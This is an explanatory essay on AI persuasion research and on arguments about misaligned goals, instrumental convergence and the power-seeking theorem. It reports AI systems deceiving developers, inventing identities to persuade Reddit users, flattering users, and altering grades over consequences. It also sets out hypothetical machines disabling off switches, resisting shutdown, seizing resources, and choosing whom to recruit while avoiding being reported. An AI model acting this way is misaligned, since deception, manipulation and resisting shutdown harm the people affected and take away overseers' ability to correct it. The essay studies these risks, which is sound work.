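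In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, false claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people who heard more of them were hardly more likely to feel that their conversation partner had lied. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had nearly 4,000 Americans each talk to an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The models could strengthen belief in the theory as well as weaken it. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to try. Such safeguards protect the public from ordinary misuse but would not restrain a machine that ignored its instructions, and AI systems have already deceived their developers in tests.

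### Election studies and fading effects

In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, more than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the average effect of earlier political advertisements, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. Similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland produced shifts of up to 10 points. About one in ten people there said they had switched to the chatbot's candidate, compared with one in 25 in the United States. David Rand, a senior author, cautions in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) that people's stated voting intentions may differ from how they actually vote.

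The *Science* study covered nearly 77,000 people in Britain and more than 700 political topics. An early version, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), reports that a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a fixed message written by the same model. Tailoring the argument to the individual added little. UK AISI found that extra training and prompting increased persuasion most, and that methods which made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Training a model only to persuade could therefore produce one that misleads people, even if nobody asked for that. *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025) reports that chatbots arguing for right-leaning politicians made more false claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. Rand thinks the chatbots copied a pattern in their training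 data.

The effects faded, though more slowly than many researchers would have expected. Between a third and a half remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their volunteers in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, and found that AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. By then, the volunteers from the donation experiment were no more generous than the control group. A single conversation could still matter if it came the day before a vote.

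Opinions and actions also respond to different things. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on behaviour. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite the same experiments as evidence that a conversation's effect on opinion may not predict its effect on action, and that dense information does less to make people act.

### From experiments to the real world

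Tadepalli questions how persuasive AI is, given that it made no visible difference to the American elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-made advertisements, more than 90 percent of it in support of Republicans, many of whom lost. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) quotes a strategist who thinks many of the advertisements were too absurd to work. Polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races, the opposite of what one would expect if the advertisements had won people over late in the campaign.

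This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the advertisements were videos and AI's strength in the experiments was in conversation. Polls can also be wrong for many other reasons.

Campaigns have tried AI conversations, but the main obstacle is getting people to take part. A Democratic firm sent over 3 million text messages through AI agents and got about 35,000 conversations, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. If one person in 25 switched sides, as in the American experiment, that would make about 1,400 switches across all the races the firm worked on, before any of the effect faded. Such numbers are far from mass control, but they can matter in a close election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

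Simon argues that persuading people is easier than getting their attention or changing settled views. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is modest because most of the money is spent on finding people who will listen. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* reports the same obstacle in that team's research.

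The best test so far is a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla 2026), which assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end. Eight weeks of quiet argument moved support for the policy by about 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation moved it by 21. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot cannot force people to sit through a debate.

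Foreign governments have struggled with the same problem. Tadepalli notes that none of the five influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject reached a real audience, and that many used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts. In CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, the political scientist Chong Ja Ian points out that some attempts may not have come to light. The operations that investigators catch may be less skilled than those they miss.

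Outside the laboratory, researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Linch reports that the accounts did better than about 98 percent of human users. The AI invented identities, including that of a rape victim. People on that forum have already agreed to listen, so the result does not show that AI can win attention. Despite this result, Linch places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in a broad sense that includes building relationships and starting movements, and gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world than to the experiments.

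Attention may be a temporary obstacle. Between 8 and 40 percent of American adults have used AI for information about elections, depending on how pollsters ask, according to CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). A chatbot that people consult every day already has their attention. Even Kalla's 1-point effect would matter if it were real and one company's chatbot produced it in every voter, since 1 percent of 150 million voters is 1.5 million people. But the company would need a near-monopoly, or rival chatbots would win some of those voters back.

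In *Persuasion as Market Making*, Binder (2026) replies to the sceptics differently, arguing that the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that benefits you both and show them true evidence of it. A machine very good at finding such bargains could get a great deal of cooperation without tricking anyone. Resistance to propaganda would not protect people, because each person would be right to accept. The danger would come from the bargains' combined effect, for example if thousands of firms each gained by handing one more decision to the same machine.

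### Leaders, advisers and single decisions

The volunteers in these experiments had little to lose by changing their minds, whereas a head of government has a record to defend and rivals who gain by exposing a bad argument. AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among Hackenburg and colleagues' better-informed volunteers, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among the less informed. Nobody has run such an experiment on ministers or generals, so any claim about them is a guess from weaker evidence.

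Advisers protect a leader from manipulation only if they have information of their own. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, told the United Nations that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The claim came largely from an Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, who later admitted making it up. Curveball did not need to meet Powell, because intelligence agencies passed his story to officials who already suspected something similar. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes how AIs could likewise influence a leader's allies, voters and sources of news, as well as the leader directly.

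Some leaders also ask chatbots for advice. Ulf Kristersson, as prime minister of Sweden, said in 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and a French rival for a second opinion. There is no evidence that these systems tried to steer him. CITP Blog's audit of 160 American ChatGPT users suggests a more ordinary risk. When the chatbot could draw on earlier conversations, its answers about the election leaned slightly towards the user's own party, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Even a lean this small could reinforce the views of a leader whose advisers already agree with them. The risk would grow if a leader's staff and rivals all relied on the same model, because a second opinion would then come from the same source as the first.

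*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* sets out a dispute about how far such influence could go. One side holds that power is like an efficient market, because people notice new methods of gaining it, adapt and push back. The other replies that some individuals have taken over whole countries, so a machine could pick a promising human and help them do the same. History supports both sides. Franz von Papen helped make Adolf Hitler chancellor of Germany in January 1933, expecting to control him, but lost nearly all influence over him within months. A machine that put someone in power might likewise lose its influence over them, unless they still needed its help.

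Shifting opinions by a few points on average is also very different from getting a specific person to take a specific action. A shift of 13 points might move someone from mild opposition to mild support, but that does not mean they would break a rule or betray an employer. But some decisions require no change of opinion. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call in which AI-generated images imitated the firm's senior staff. The employee was already willing to follow instructions from superiors, so the criminals only had to impersonate them.

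A machine looking for help could also choose whom to approach. Suppose it asks people one after another to do something forbidden. Each agrees with probability p, and each who refuses reports the request with probability q, which ends the attempt. The chance that someone agrees before anyone reports it is

p / (p + (1 − p) × q).

If 1 person in 100 would agree and 1 in 10 of the others would report the machine, it succeeds about 9 percent of the time, however many people it can ask. If only 1 in 100 of the others would report it, it succeeds about 50 percent of the time. A failed attempt at persuasion is therefore riskier than a failed attempt at a proof, which has almost no consequences, and a machine could gain as much by making its requests look innocent as by becoming more persuasive.

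## Why a machine might have goals its makers did not intend

"Rebel", the usual word for a machine that turns on its makers, is misleading. It comes from a Latin verb meaning "to make war again", which Roman writers used of conquered peoples. A rebel resents somebody's rule and wants to be free of it. The machines in Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", are rebels in this sense.

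The argument that machines could turn against humans requires only a system that steers towards outcomes its makers did not choose. The system need not be conscious or resentful. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, explains that Yudkowsky and Soares use "want" in this limited sense when they write that a chess program wants to win. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) compares the danger with the way people treat orangutans. Most people wish orangutans well, but people still clear the forests for land.

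### The orthogonality thesis

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that a machine could be far more intelligent than us without being wiser, and so might still do terrible things, contrary to what many people expect. Its orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, "more or less any level of intelligence" can be combined with "more or less any final goal". By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to ends, and a final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. A superintelligence could therefore devote itself to making paperclips, or to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

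Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The idea goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Someone who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry. Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. If Hume is right, learning more facts can change how a machine pursues its final goals but not what those goals are.

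Many philosophers reject Hume's view. Some think that certain truths, such as the wrongness of cruelty, motivate anyone who fully grasps them, so a truly intelligent being would see what is right and do it. Bostrom replies that the thesis could hold even if they are right. A machine might have another desire strong enough to override the moral one, or it might be excellent at planning but lack whatever lets people grasp moral truths. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined someone who cares about all their future pain except pain on Tuesdays. Parfit thought this irrational, but such a person could still be brilliant at getting what they want, and that is the ability that would make a machine dangerous. A machine that discovered the moral truth might also displease its makers. If eating meat is a grave wrong, for example, such a machine would probably side with the animals.

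The orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible, and a kind superintelligence is as compatible with it as one that makes paperclips. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis does not imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal. The thesis means that we can't count on intelligence to make a machine good, but it leaves open which goals real machines are likely to have. Bostrom also thought it would be easier to build an AI that counts sand than one with humanlike values. The opposite seems true of today's general-purpose systems, since language models can discuss fairness and kindness fluently, but nobody knows how to give one the sole goal of counting sand. To show that bad goals are likely, one has to look at how training shapes a system.

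### Rewarding a proxy

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, so developers have to turn what they want into something that a program or a person can score. They can rarely do this exactly, so they score a proxy, something that usually goes along with the real aim. If a system finds a way to raise the score without achieving the aim, the algorithm strengthens that behaviour too. Researchers call this reward misspecification.

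Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a system whose makers wanted it to put a red Lego brick on top of a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of one part of the red brick when the system let go. The system learned to turn the red brick, which raised that part and was easier than stacking. Another program, rewarded for leaving few tomatoes visibly unwatered, learned to put a bucket over its head.

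A small error in the score can change behaviour completely. Suppose that people approve of 70 percent of honest answers and 75 percent of flattering ones. If a model flatters in a share x of its answers, its average approval is

0.70 + 0.05x,

which is highest when x = 1. Training that did nothing except raise approval would therefore produce a model that always flatters, even though the bias was only five points and nobody had asked for flattery. Developers can limit the effect by stopping the training early or by scoring other things as well.

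Stuart Russell's best-known example, which Thorstad quotes, involves the same mistake with a much more powerful machine. People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours it has read all the medical research and proposed millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumour so that it can test the compounds on them. This is the fastest way to find a cure, and the request left out everything that people thought too obvious to mention.

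### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

A system can learn the wrong goal even if its reward measures exactly what its makers want. Researchers built a game in which a program earned its reward by opening chests, and each chest required a key. Suppose a training level has ten chests and five keys. Every key is useful, so a program that aims to collect keys behaves much like one that collects them only to open chests. Both earn about the same reward, so training does little to favour either. Thorstad reports that in levels with plenty of keys, the program collected keys and ignored the chests. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

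*IABIED Book Review* describes a similar result from 2022. Researchers rewarded an AI for reaching a coin, which they always put at the end of a game level. When they moved the coin to random places, the AI still ran to the end and rarely got the coin. The goals "go to the coin", "go to the end" and "go to something round and yellow" had all fitted the training equally well.

Developers can fix this fault by moving the coin around during training. But they have to think of the ambiguity first, and they cannot reproduce every situation. For example, they cannot give a model real control of a country to find out what it would do. Thorstad accepts that both kinds of error occur and may escape detection, partly because large models are hard to interpret, but he objects that many of the examples depend on very simple systems.

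### Grown, not crafted

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can choose the goals of a superintelligence built with anything like present methods, however carefully they reward it. They call today's AI "grown, not crafted". Engineers do not write the mechanisms that training produces, so they cannot simply insert a wish to help people. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI must keep working around obstacles to succeed at many kinds of task, so training it to succeed trains it to want things.

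*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses evolution to explain why a machine's unintended goals would be strange. Natural selection favoured squirrels that left more descendants, but squirrels hide nuts because they have an urge to, not in order to have descendants. Their ancestors had to survive the winter long before any of them could plan for it, and a simple urge was easier for evolution to produce than an understanding of winter.

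The human taste for sweetness has a similar origin. Our ancestors knew nothing about nutrition, but sweet foods usually contained energy, so those who enjoyed them were more likely to survive. Once people could make their own foods, they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides no energy. By then they understood nutrition, but they still liked sweetness.

On this account, training gives a chatbot a mixture of urges that together produce helpful answers, though none of them is a wish to help. If the chatbot later becomes far more capable, it may find things that satisfy those urges better than helping people does. The book describes a hypothetical chatbot called Mink, trained to delight its users so that they keep paying. Astral Codex Ten describes possible outcomes if Mink became superintelligent. If training had given Mink exactly the intended goal, it would put people in cages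 and make them express delight. If the goal had one small complication, Mink would prefer artificial conversation partners and kill the people. With a somewhat larger complication, it would prefer strings of nonsense to conversation, much as opioids can affect the brain's reward system more strongly than ordinary pleasures do.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect many such complications at once. They conclude that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", and that human extinction would be a side effect.

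*Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* objects that the book barely justifies this conclusion. The reviewer finds it more natural to expect that a system trained to do something will prefer to do it, and asks for counterexamples. The games with coins and keys provide some, but they show simple mistakes, nothing nearly as strange as Mink.

### Testing the comparison with evolution

Evolution shows that a process which selects for one thing can produce minds that pursue another, but not how often this happens, because humans are the only species intelligent enough to make the comparison useful. Even in humans, the two were slow to diverge. The world's population has grown about eightfold since 1800, so human drives went on spreading human genes long after people began to transform their surroundings. Birth rates in more than half of all countries have only recently fallen below the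 level that replaces the population. Tests at an earlier stage would have missed the problem, although the delay may also seem reassuring.

Training differs from evolution in ways that should make it easier to control. In *My objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Quintin Pope points out that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not make them want it. Language models encounter human values throughout their training. Kraus notes that engineers can also pause training, test the model and change the process, which nobody could do with evolution.

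Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu add that evolution can act only on genes, which contain none of what an animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every connection in a network directly. But *IABIED Book Review* points out that a common training method has two stages, as evolution does. Developers first train a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the chatbot to score well with that model. Evolution likewise produced the brain's reward system, which shaped what each person learned. Errors in the first stage can distort what is learned in the second.

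*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training an AI to breeding animals, where people deliberately choose the traits. Dogs are an encouraging example, since breeders wanted friendly animals and mostly got them. But border collies, bred to herd sheep, sometimes try to herd cars. Breeders are also much more intelligent than dogs, whereas the makers of a superintelligence would be less intelligent than it.

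In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute restates the argument without appealing to evolution. He argues that selecting for success tends to produce minds with many internal forces that happen to balance during training. He sees signs of such conflicting drives in today's models. For example, a model may follow its safety training in English but abandon it when the user switches to Portuguese. He thinks companies suppress the symptoms without understanding the causes.

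This version can be checked against real systems, and the evidence is mixed. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith replies that quite basic training has produced good behaviour that carries over fairly well to new situations. He thinks people who treat a model's failures as evidence of danger should also learn from its successes.

### Whether a capable machine must want anything

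Changing Lanes' *Book Review* disputes an earlier step, arguing that Yudkowsky and Soares never show that a capable AI must want anything. Their example is a self-driving taxi. A taxi that had memorised directions for Toronto would get lost in Los Angeles, so a good one has to map any city and plan its own route. Yudkowsky and Soares think this flexibility requires wanting to arrive. The reviewer answers that the taxi's program finds a way around a closed road, just as a chess program defends its queen, because its design produces that output from that input, and that this gives it no lasting goal to protect from its owners.

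The objection is only partly right. If "want" means steering towards an outcome, the taxi wants to arrive, and calling this a calculation makes no difference to where it goes. But the book's conclusion depends on goals that persist from task to task, which is different from steering during one journey. Persistent goals may arise for commercial reasons even if intelligence does not require them. Kraus notes that companies are trying to build agents that pursue goals with less supervision because such agents could be useful and profitable.

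A report from Anthropic has since moved the reviewer a little towards the book's view. Researchers there asked models to grade transcripts and told them that a negative judgement would lead to "punishment" for the author. The models judged about 74 percent of the transcripts positively. When the researchers said instead that a positive judgement would lead to punishment, the models judged 3 percent of the same transcripts positively. Changing Lanes concludes that the models were steering by expected consequences, which is "not yet a goal" but comes close to one. The models may have been imitating merciful people, but a concern outside the grading task still changed the grades.

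Yann LeCun regards drives as a design choice. In a 2019 article in Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, so machines need not have it. LeCun has since proposed systems whose basic objectives are written by engineers and cannot be changed by training. This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence automatically brings ambition, but it is less reassuring about language models, because their developers do not choose each drive separately. Some chatbots have flattered people into delusions, for example, though nobody designed them to. Engineers who write an objective by hand still have to write the right one, which was the problem in Russell's cancer example. A machine might also protect itself as a means to some other goal, without any built-in drive to survive.

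### Understanding a value and holding it

Thorstad objects that the cancer example assumes a machine with a primitive understanding of instructions. He told GPT-4o, by then an old model, to imagine that it was superintelligent, with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours. It replied that it would not, because the purpose was to save lives and end suffering. Thorstad argues that language models understand such unstated limits and are therefore much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal.

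The main reply is that a system can understand a value without holding it. A successful con artist has to understand honesty and trust very well. A model that predicts human text likewise has to learn what people mean by "honest", whether or not it behaves honestly. For example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the new version flattered users too much, even though GPT-4o could easily explain what is wrong with flattery.

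Thorstad's test is therefore better evidence about instructions than about rewards. People can now usually expect a machine to interpret a vague order sensibly, which makes Russell's story less plausible as a literal forecast. But the system that turned the Lego brick did so because an algorithm had adjusted it to raise a score, not because it had misunderstood an order. Developers use the same kind of algorithm to train language models.

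Carlsmith agrees that a model can know what honesty means without being motivated by it. But he thinks the knowledge helps, because a model learns concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, so later training can build on them instead of producing a crude substitute.

In *More Was Possible*, Collier argues that AI being "grown" may count against Yudkowsky and Soares's book, because AI grows from human writing. So far its misbehaviour has had familiar motives. The book cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which tried to break up a journalist's marriage, as an example of alien behaviour, but Collier sees ordinary jealous rage. This weakens the prediction that AI will want things as strange as Mink's nonsense strings. It is less reassuring about safety, because human motives have also led to wars.

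### Counting possible goals

Some pessimists argue that only a tiny share of the goals a mind could have would let people survive and flourish. They conclude that if nobody can aim the training precisely, the machine will almost certainly end up with a bad goal. *IABIED Book Review* describes a reply from the essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence of AI doom*, which uses the same reasoning to reach the false conclusion that neural networks cannot learn general patterns.

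A simple example shows why that reasoning fails. Suppose a network has to find the pattern behind the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The line y = x fits them, but so does

y = x + c × x(x − 1)(x − 2)

for any number c, because the added part is zero at all three points. At x = 3 the formula gives 3 + 6c. If the line is the true pattern, every value of c except zero gives a wrong prediction, so by counting alone the network would almost certainly be wrong. Real networks often predict new cases well, because training does not pick at random among the patterns that fit. It tends to favour simpler ones.

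The number of possible bad goals is therefore not evidence that a machine will have one until somebody shows which goals training favours. But a preference for simple goals does not guarantee a good result, because the simplest goal may be the wrong one. For example, "go to the end" may be easier to learn than "find the coin". If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies points out that much of a chatbot's training fits two goals equally well: helping people and getting them to say it helped. When an unhelpful answer fools the person scoring it, training favours the goal of winning approval.

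### How wrong a goal has to be

Thorstad also objects that misalignment can be too slight to cause harm. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea, for example, would be misaligned but harmless. Fears of catastrophe would be justified only if a machine cared far too little about human disempowerment, or cared so much about something else that it outweighed everything people could lose. Thorstad argues that no known case of goal misgeneralisation comes close to this.

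Whether a small error stays harmless depends on how far the machine can pursue it. Suppose a machine ranks outcomes by

h + 0.01x,

where h is human welfare, which cannot exceed 100, and x is the amount of something people do not care about. If the machine can make at most 1,000 units of x, they add only 10 points, so it would never give up more than a tenth of human welfare for them. If it can make a million units, they add 10,000 points, and human welfare hardly matters to the choice. The machine has become dangerous without any change in its goal. But if its interest in x levelled off, as many human desires do, and could never add more than 10 points, extra power would not have this effect.

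Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a nearly perfect set of values could end badly. In "Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a superintelligence that shares every human value except the love of novelty and repeats the same "best" day forever. They do not expect an AI's values to come this close to human ones, because engineers skilled enough to get that close could probably have avoided the remaining error.

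Carlsmith accepts that a machine that pursued slightly wrong long-term values with extreme power would ruin the future, but he thinks developers don't have to build one. They could aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power. Its reasons for refusing would not have to be humanlike, and it would have to refuse only in the dangerous situations that actually arise. Similarly, an image classifier can be reliable enough to use even if it makes mistakes that no person would make.

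This approach tolerates more error, but a machine with a long-term aim might still find a harmful plan that its refusals did not cover. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, says it seems "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AI to turn down power if it has strange drives. If people have to rely on this with early systems, he wants them to stop as soon as they can.

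## Why almost any goal might lead a machine to seek power

Even a machine whose only goal is to count grains of sand would have reason to acquire more computers, so that it could count faster, and to stop people from dismantling it, so that it could keep counting. This example illustrates the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as survival, resources and power. If the thesis is true, people have reason to fear a capable machine even when they don't know its goals, and most mistakes in training those goals could be dangerous.

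### Chess robots and coffee robots

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He described several "drives" that he expected in any sufficiently advanced AI unless its designers deliberately counteracted them. His example was a robot built to play chess. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that. More computing power would improve its play, so it also has a reason to take other people's computers. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference talk about the paper, he predicted that a carelessly designed chess robot would act like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

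The robot would also have a reason to protect its goal. A machine that loves books would have a reason to resist being given the goal of burning them, because it would then destroy what it now values. Omohundro allows a few exceptions. For example, a machine might gain by adopting a desire for revenge and letting others know about it, because this would deter attackers.

Omohundro assumes that advanced machines will pursue their goals consistently. He argues that inconsistent machines would waste resources. A machine that preferred Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could spend all its money travelling in a circle. He expects a machine able to improve itself to remove such weaknesses. Bostrom is less sure, because an agent that does not expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies may gain little by removing them.

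Russell gives a shorter version in *Human Compatible*, where a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on because it can't fetch coffee if it is dead. The robot does not need to fear death. Let the coffee be worth 1 to it, let q be the chance that somebody switches it off before it delivers the coffee, and let c be the cost of disabling its off switch. It expects 1 − q if it leaves the switch alone and 1 − c if it disables the switch, so it disables the switch whenever

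c < q.

Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, and there is a 5 percent chance that someone will switch it off first. If disabling the off switch reduces the value of the coffee by only 1 percent, the robot disables it. The same calculation works for almost any other task. But it leaves out any other goals the robot might have, such as obeying its owner, and much of the dispute is about whether that omission matters.

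In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro recalls that a nine-year-old nephew followed the logic easily, while some people at early lectures stood up, red-faced, and screamed.

### Bostrom's five means

Bostrom gave the thesis its standard form in 2012. He listed five things that would help achieve many final goals in many situations: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and a goal can matter only as a means to something else. People file tax returns to stay out of trouble, for example, without feeling any urge to file them.

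Bostrom added several qualifications. Software that can copy itself has little reason to protect one particular copy, so keeping its goal may matter more to it than surviving. Greater intelligence is also not always worth the resources it requires. For example, a young sea squirt swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its brain.

Bostrom thought resources were different because a superintelligence could find a use for almost any amount of them. If it could build spacecraft that copied themselves, it would have to build only the first one to spread across the galaxy. Even a machine whose goals concerned only one planet could use the extra material to build defences around it. This argument assumes the machine has no serious rivals. Bostrom thought competition between superintelligences might change the conclusion in ways that nobody fully understood.

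### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one:

- Power would help with most goals.
- Most intelligent agents would pursue power.
- They would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

The claim that power would help with most goals is true almost by definition if "power" means the ability to get what one wants without giving anything up, as the philosopher Gallow notes in *Instrumental Divergence*. The claim is less certain if "power" means something more demanding. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that neither of two leading accounts supports the dangerous version of the thesis.

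It is harder to show that agents would pursue power. Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most agents have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others for one. Gallow adds that being a billionaire would help with most people's goals, yet few people try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail.

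It is harder still to show that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity. Nearly everyone wants some money, and most people are content to earn it. Few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because most people would not enjoy ruling it.

Some defenders of the thesis reply that a superintelligence could gain power with so few drawbacks that it would have little reason to hold back. Gallow answers that a drawback is whatever an agent doesn't want, so nobody can say that a machine would face few of them without assuming something about its desires. This answer is only partly convincing, because greater ability reduces the time that a plan takes and the chance that it fails, whatever the machine wants. But Gallow's point does apply to other drawbacks, since greater ability doesn't make a machine that cares about honesty any more willing to lie.

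The bank example also depends on Thorstad's decency. It shows that an agent can find power useful and still refuse to take it, but a machine would refuse only if its training had given it similar scruples.

### The power-seeking theorem

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to give the argument a mathematical basis. Their model world has a finite number of states, such as "robot in the kitchen" or "robot switched off". At each step the agent takes an action, which moves it to another state or leaves it where it is. A reward function assigns each state a number, its reward. The agent discounts the future, so a reward one step later counts γ times as much, where γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts about a thousandth as much as one now. An optimal policy is one whose actions bring the largest total of discounted rewards.

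Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure the power of a state s by averaging over many reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of (V(s) − R(s)).

Here V(s) is the largest total reward the agent can obtain starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction at the front turns the total into a reward per step.

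Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A robot that is permanently switched off can reach only one state, whose reward averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2. A robot that can immediately move to either of two states, and then stay there, can choose the higher of two random rewards, which averages 2/3. With n such states to choose from, its power is n / (n + 1). More options mean more power, although each new option adds less than the one before.

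The theorem is about which actions are best under "most reward functions". Turner and colleagues define "most" by taking any reward function and reassigning its numbers to the states in every possible order. An action is best under most reward functions if it is best under at least as many of these versions as the alternative is.

Suppose a robot can end up permanently in the kitchen, in the garden, in the garage or switched off, and is so patient that only the final state matters. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these four states in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. Each state gets the highest reward in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 of them, so the robot avoids shutdown in the other 18. It does so because staying on leads to three of the four end states, not because it has a special dislike of being off. If there were 100 end states, shutdown would be best in only 1 percent of the ways to assign the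 rewards.

The theorem extends this reasoning to more complicated worlds. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who dies reaches a single "game over" state, while a living player can still reach thousands of others. So under most reward functions, optimal play avoids dying immediately, even though few of those reward functions resemble the game's real score.

Turner and colleagues concluded that optimal agents would generally stop people from turning them off if they could. They also conjectured that such agents would gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

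These results apply to agents that make perfect choices and can see everything relevant about the state of the world. The result about shutdown also requires a completely patient agent. If γ is 0, the agent considers only the next state, so the options beyond it make no difference.

### What the theorem leaves open

Thorstad makes three objections to using the theorem as evidence for a takeover. One, which he calls "premise shifting", is that resistance to shutdown is no reason to expect a machine to try to disempower people. Such resistance would matter a great deal if the machine were already trying, because people could not switch it off. Power in the theorem's sense means being well placed to reach one's goals, so a machine devoted to saving whales would seek it too. Gallow points out that disempowering humans might reduce a machine's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact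 with.

Given this objection, the theorem doesn't support the conclusion that a machine would take over the world. The objection offers less reassurance that people could control a single machine, because they have already lost some of their power over a machine if they can't switch it off.

Thorstad's second objection uses an imaginary place called Dreamland. Engineers replace the shutdown state with a large group of harmless states, in which the machine does nothing but count sheep inside its own computer. Once it enters Dreamland, it can move between these states but never leave. In the robot example, suppose Dreamland contains 97 end states, and the kitchen, the garden and the garage bring the total to 100. The best end state is then in Dreamland in 97 percent of the orders. Either engineers can make most machines harmless just by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible machine would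 treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same. In the second case, the number of states is a poor guide to what the machine will do, including whether it will avoid shutdown.

Dreamland is a strong objection to arguments that count states, but it does not affect Omohundro's argument, which is about cause and effect. A robot that wants to fetch coffee has the same reason to avoid Dreamland as to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee in either case.

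The remaining objection is that an agent acts on its own values, whatever other versions of those values would favour. Thorstad rates helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would rob her if the two numbers were swapped, but he could not easily have ended up with those values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more criminal versions of his values without making him any more dangerous. As with the curves through three points, counting the possibilities does not show which are likely, because training does not select among them at random. Turner and colleagues had themselves warned that some of the reassigned reward functions might be more likely than others in practice.

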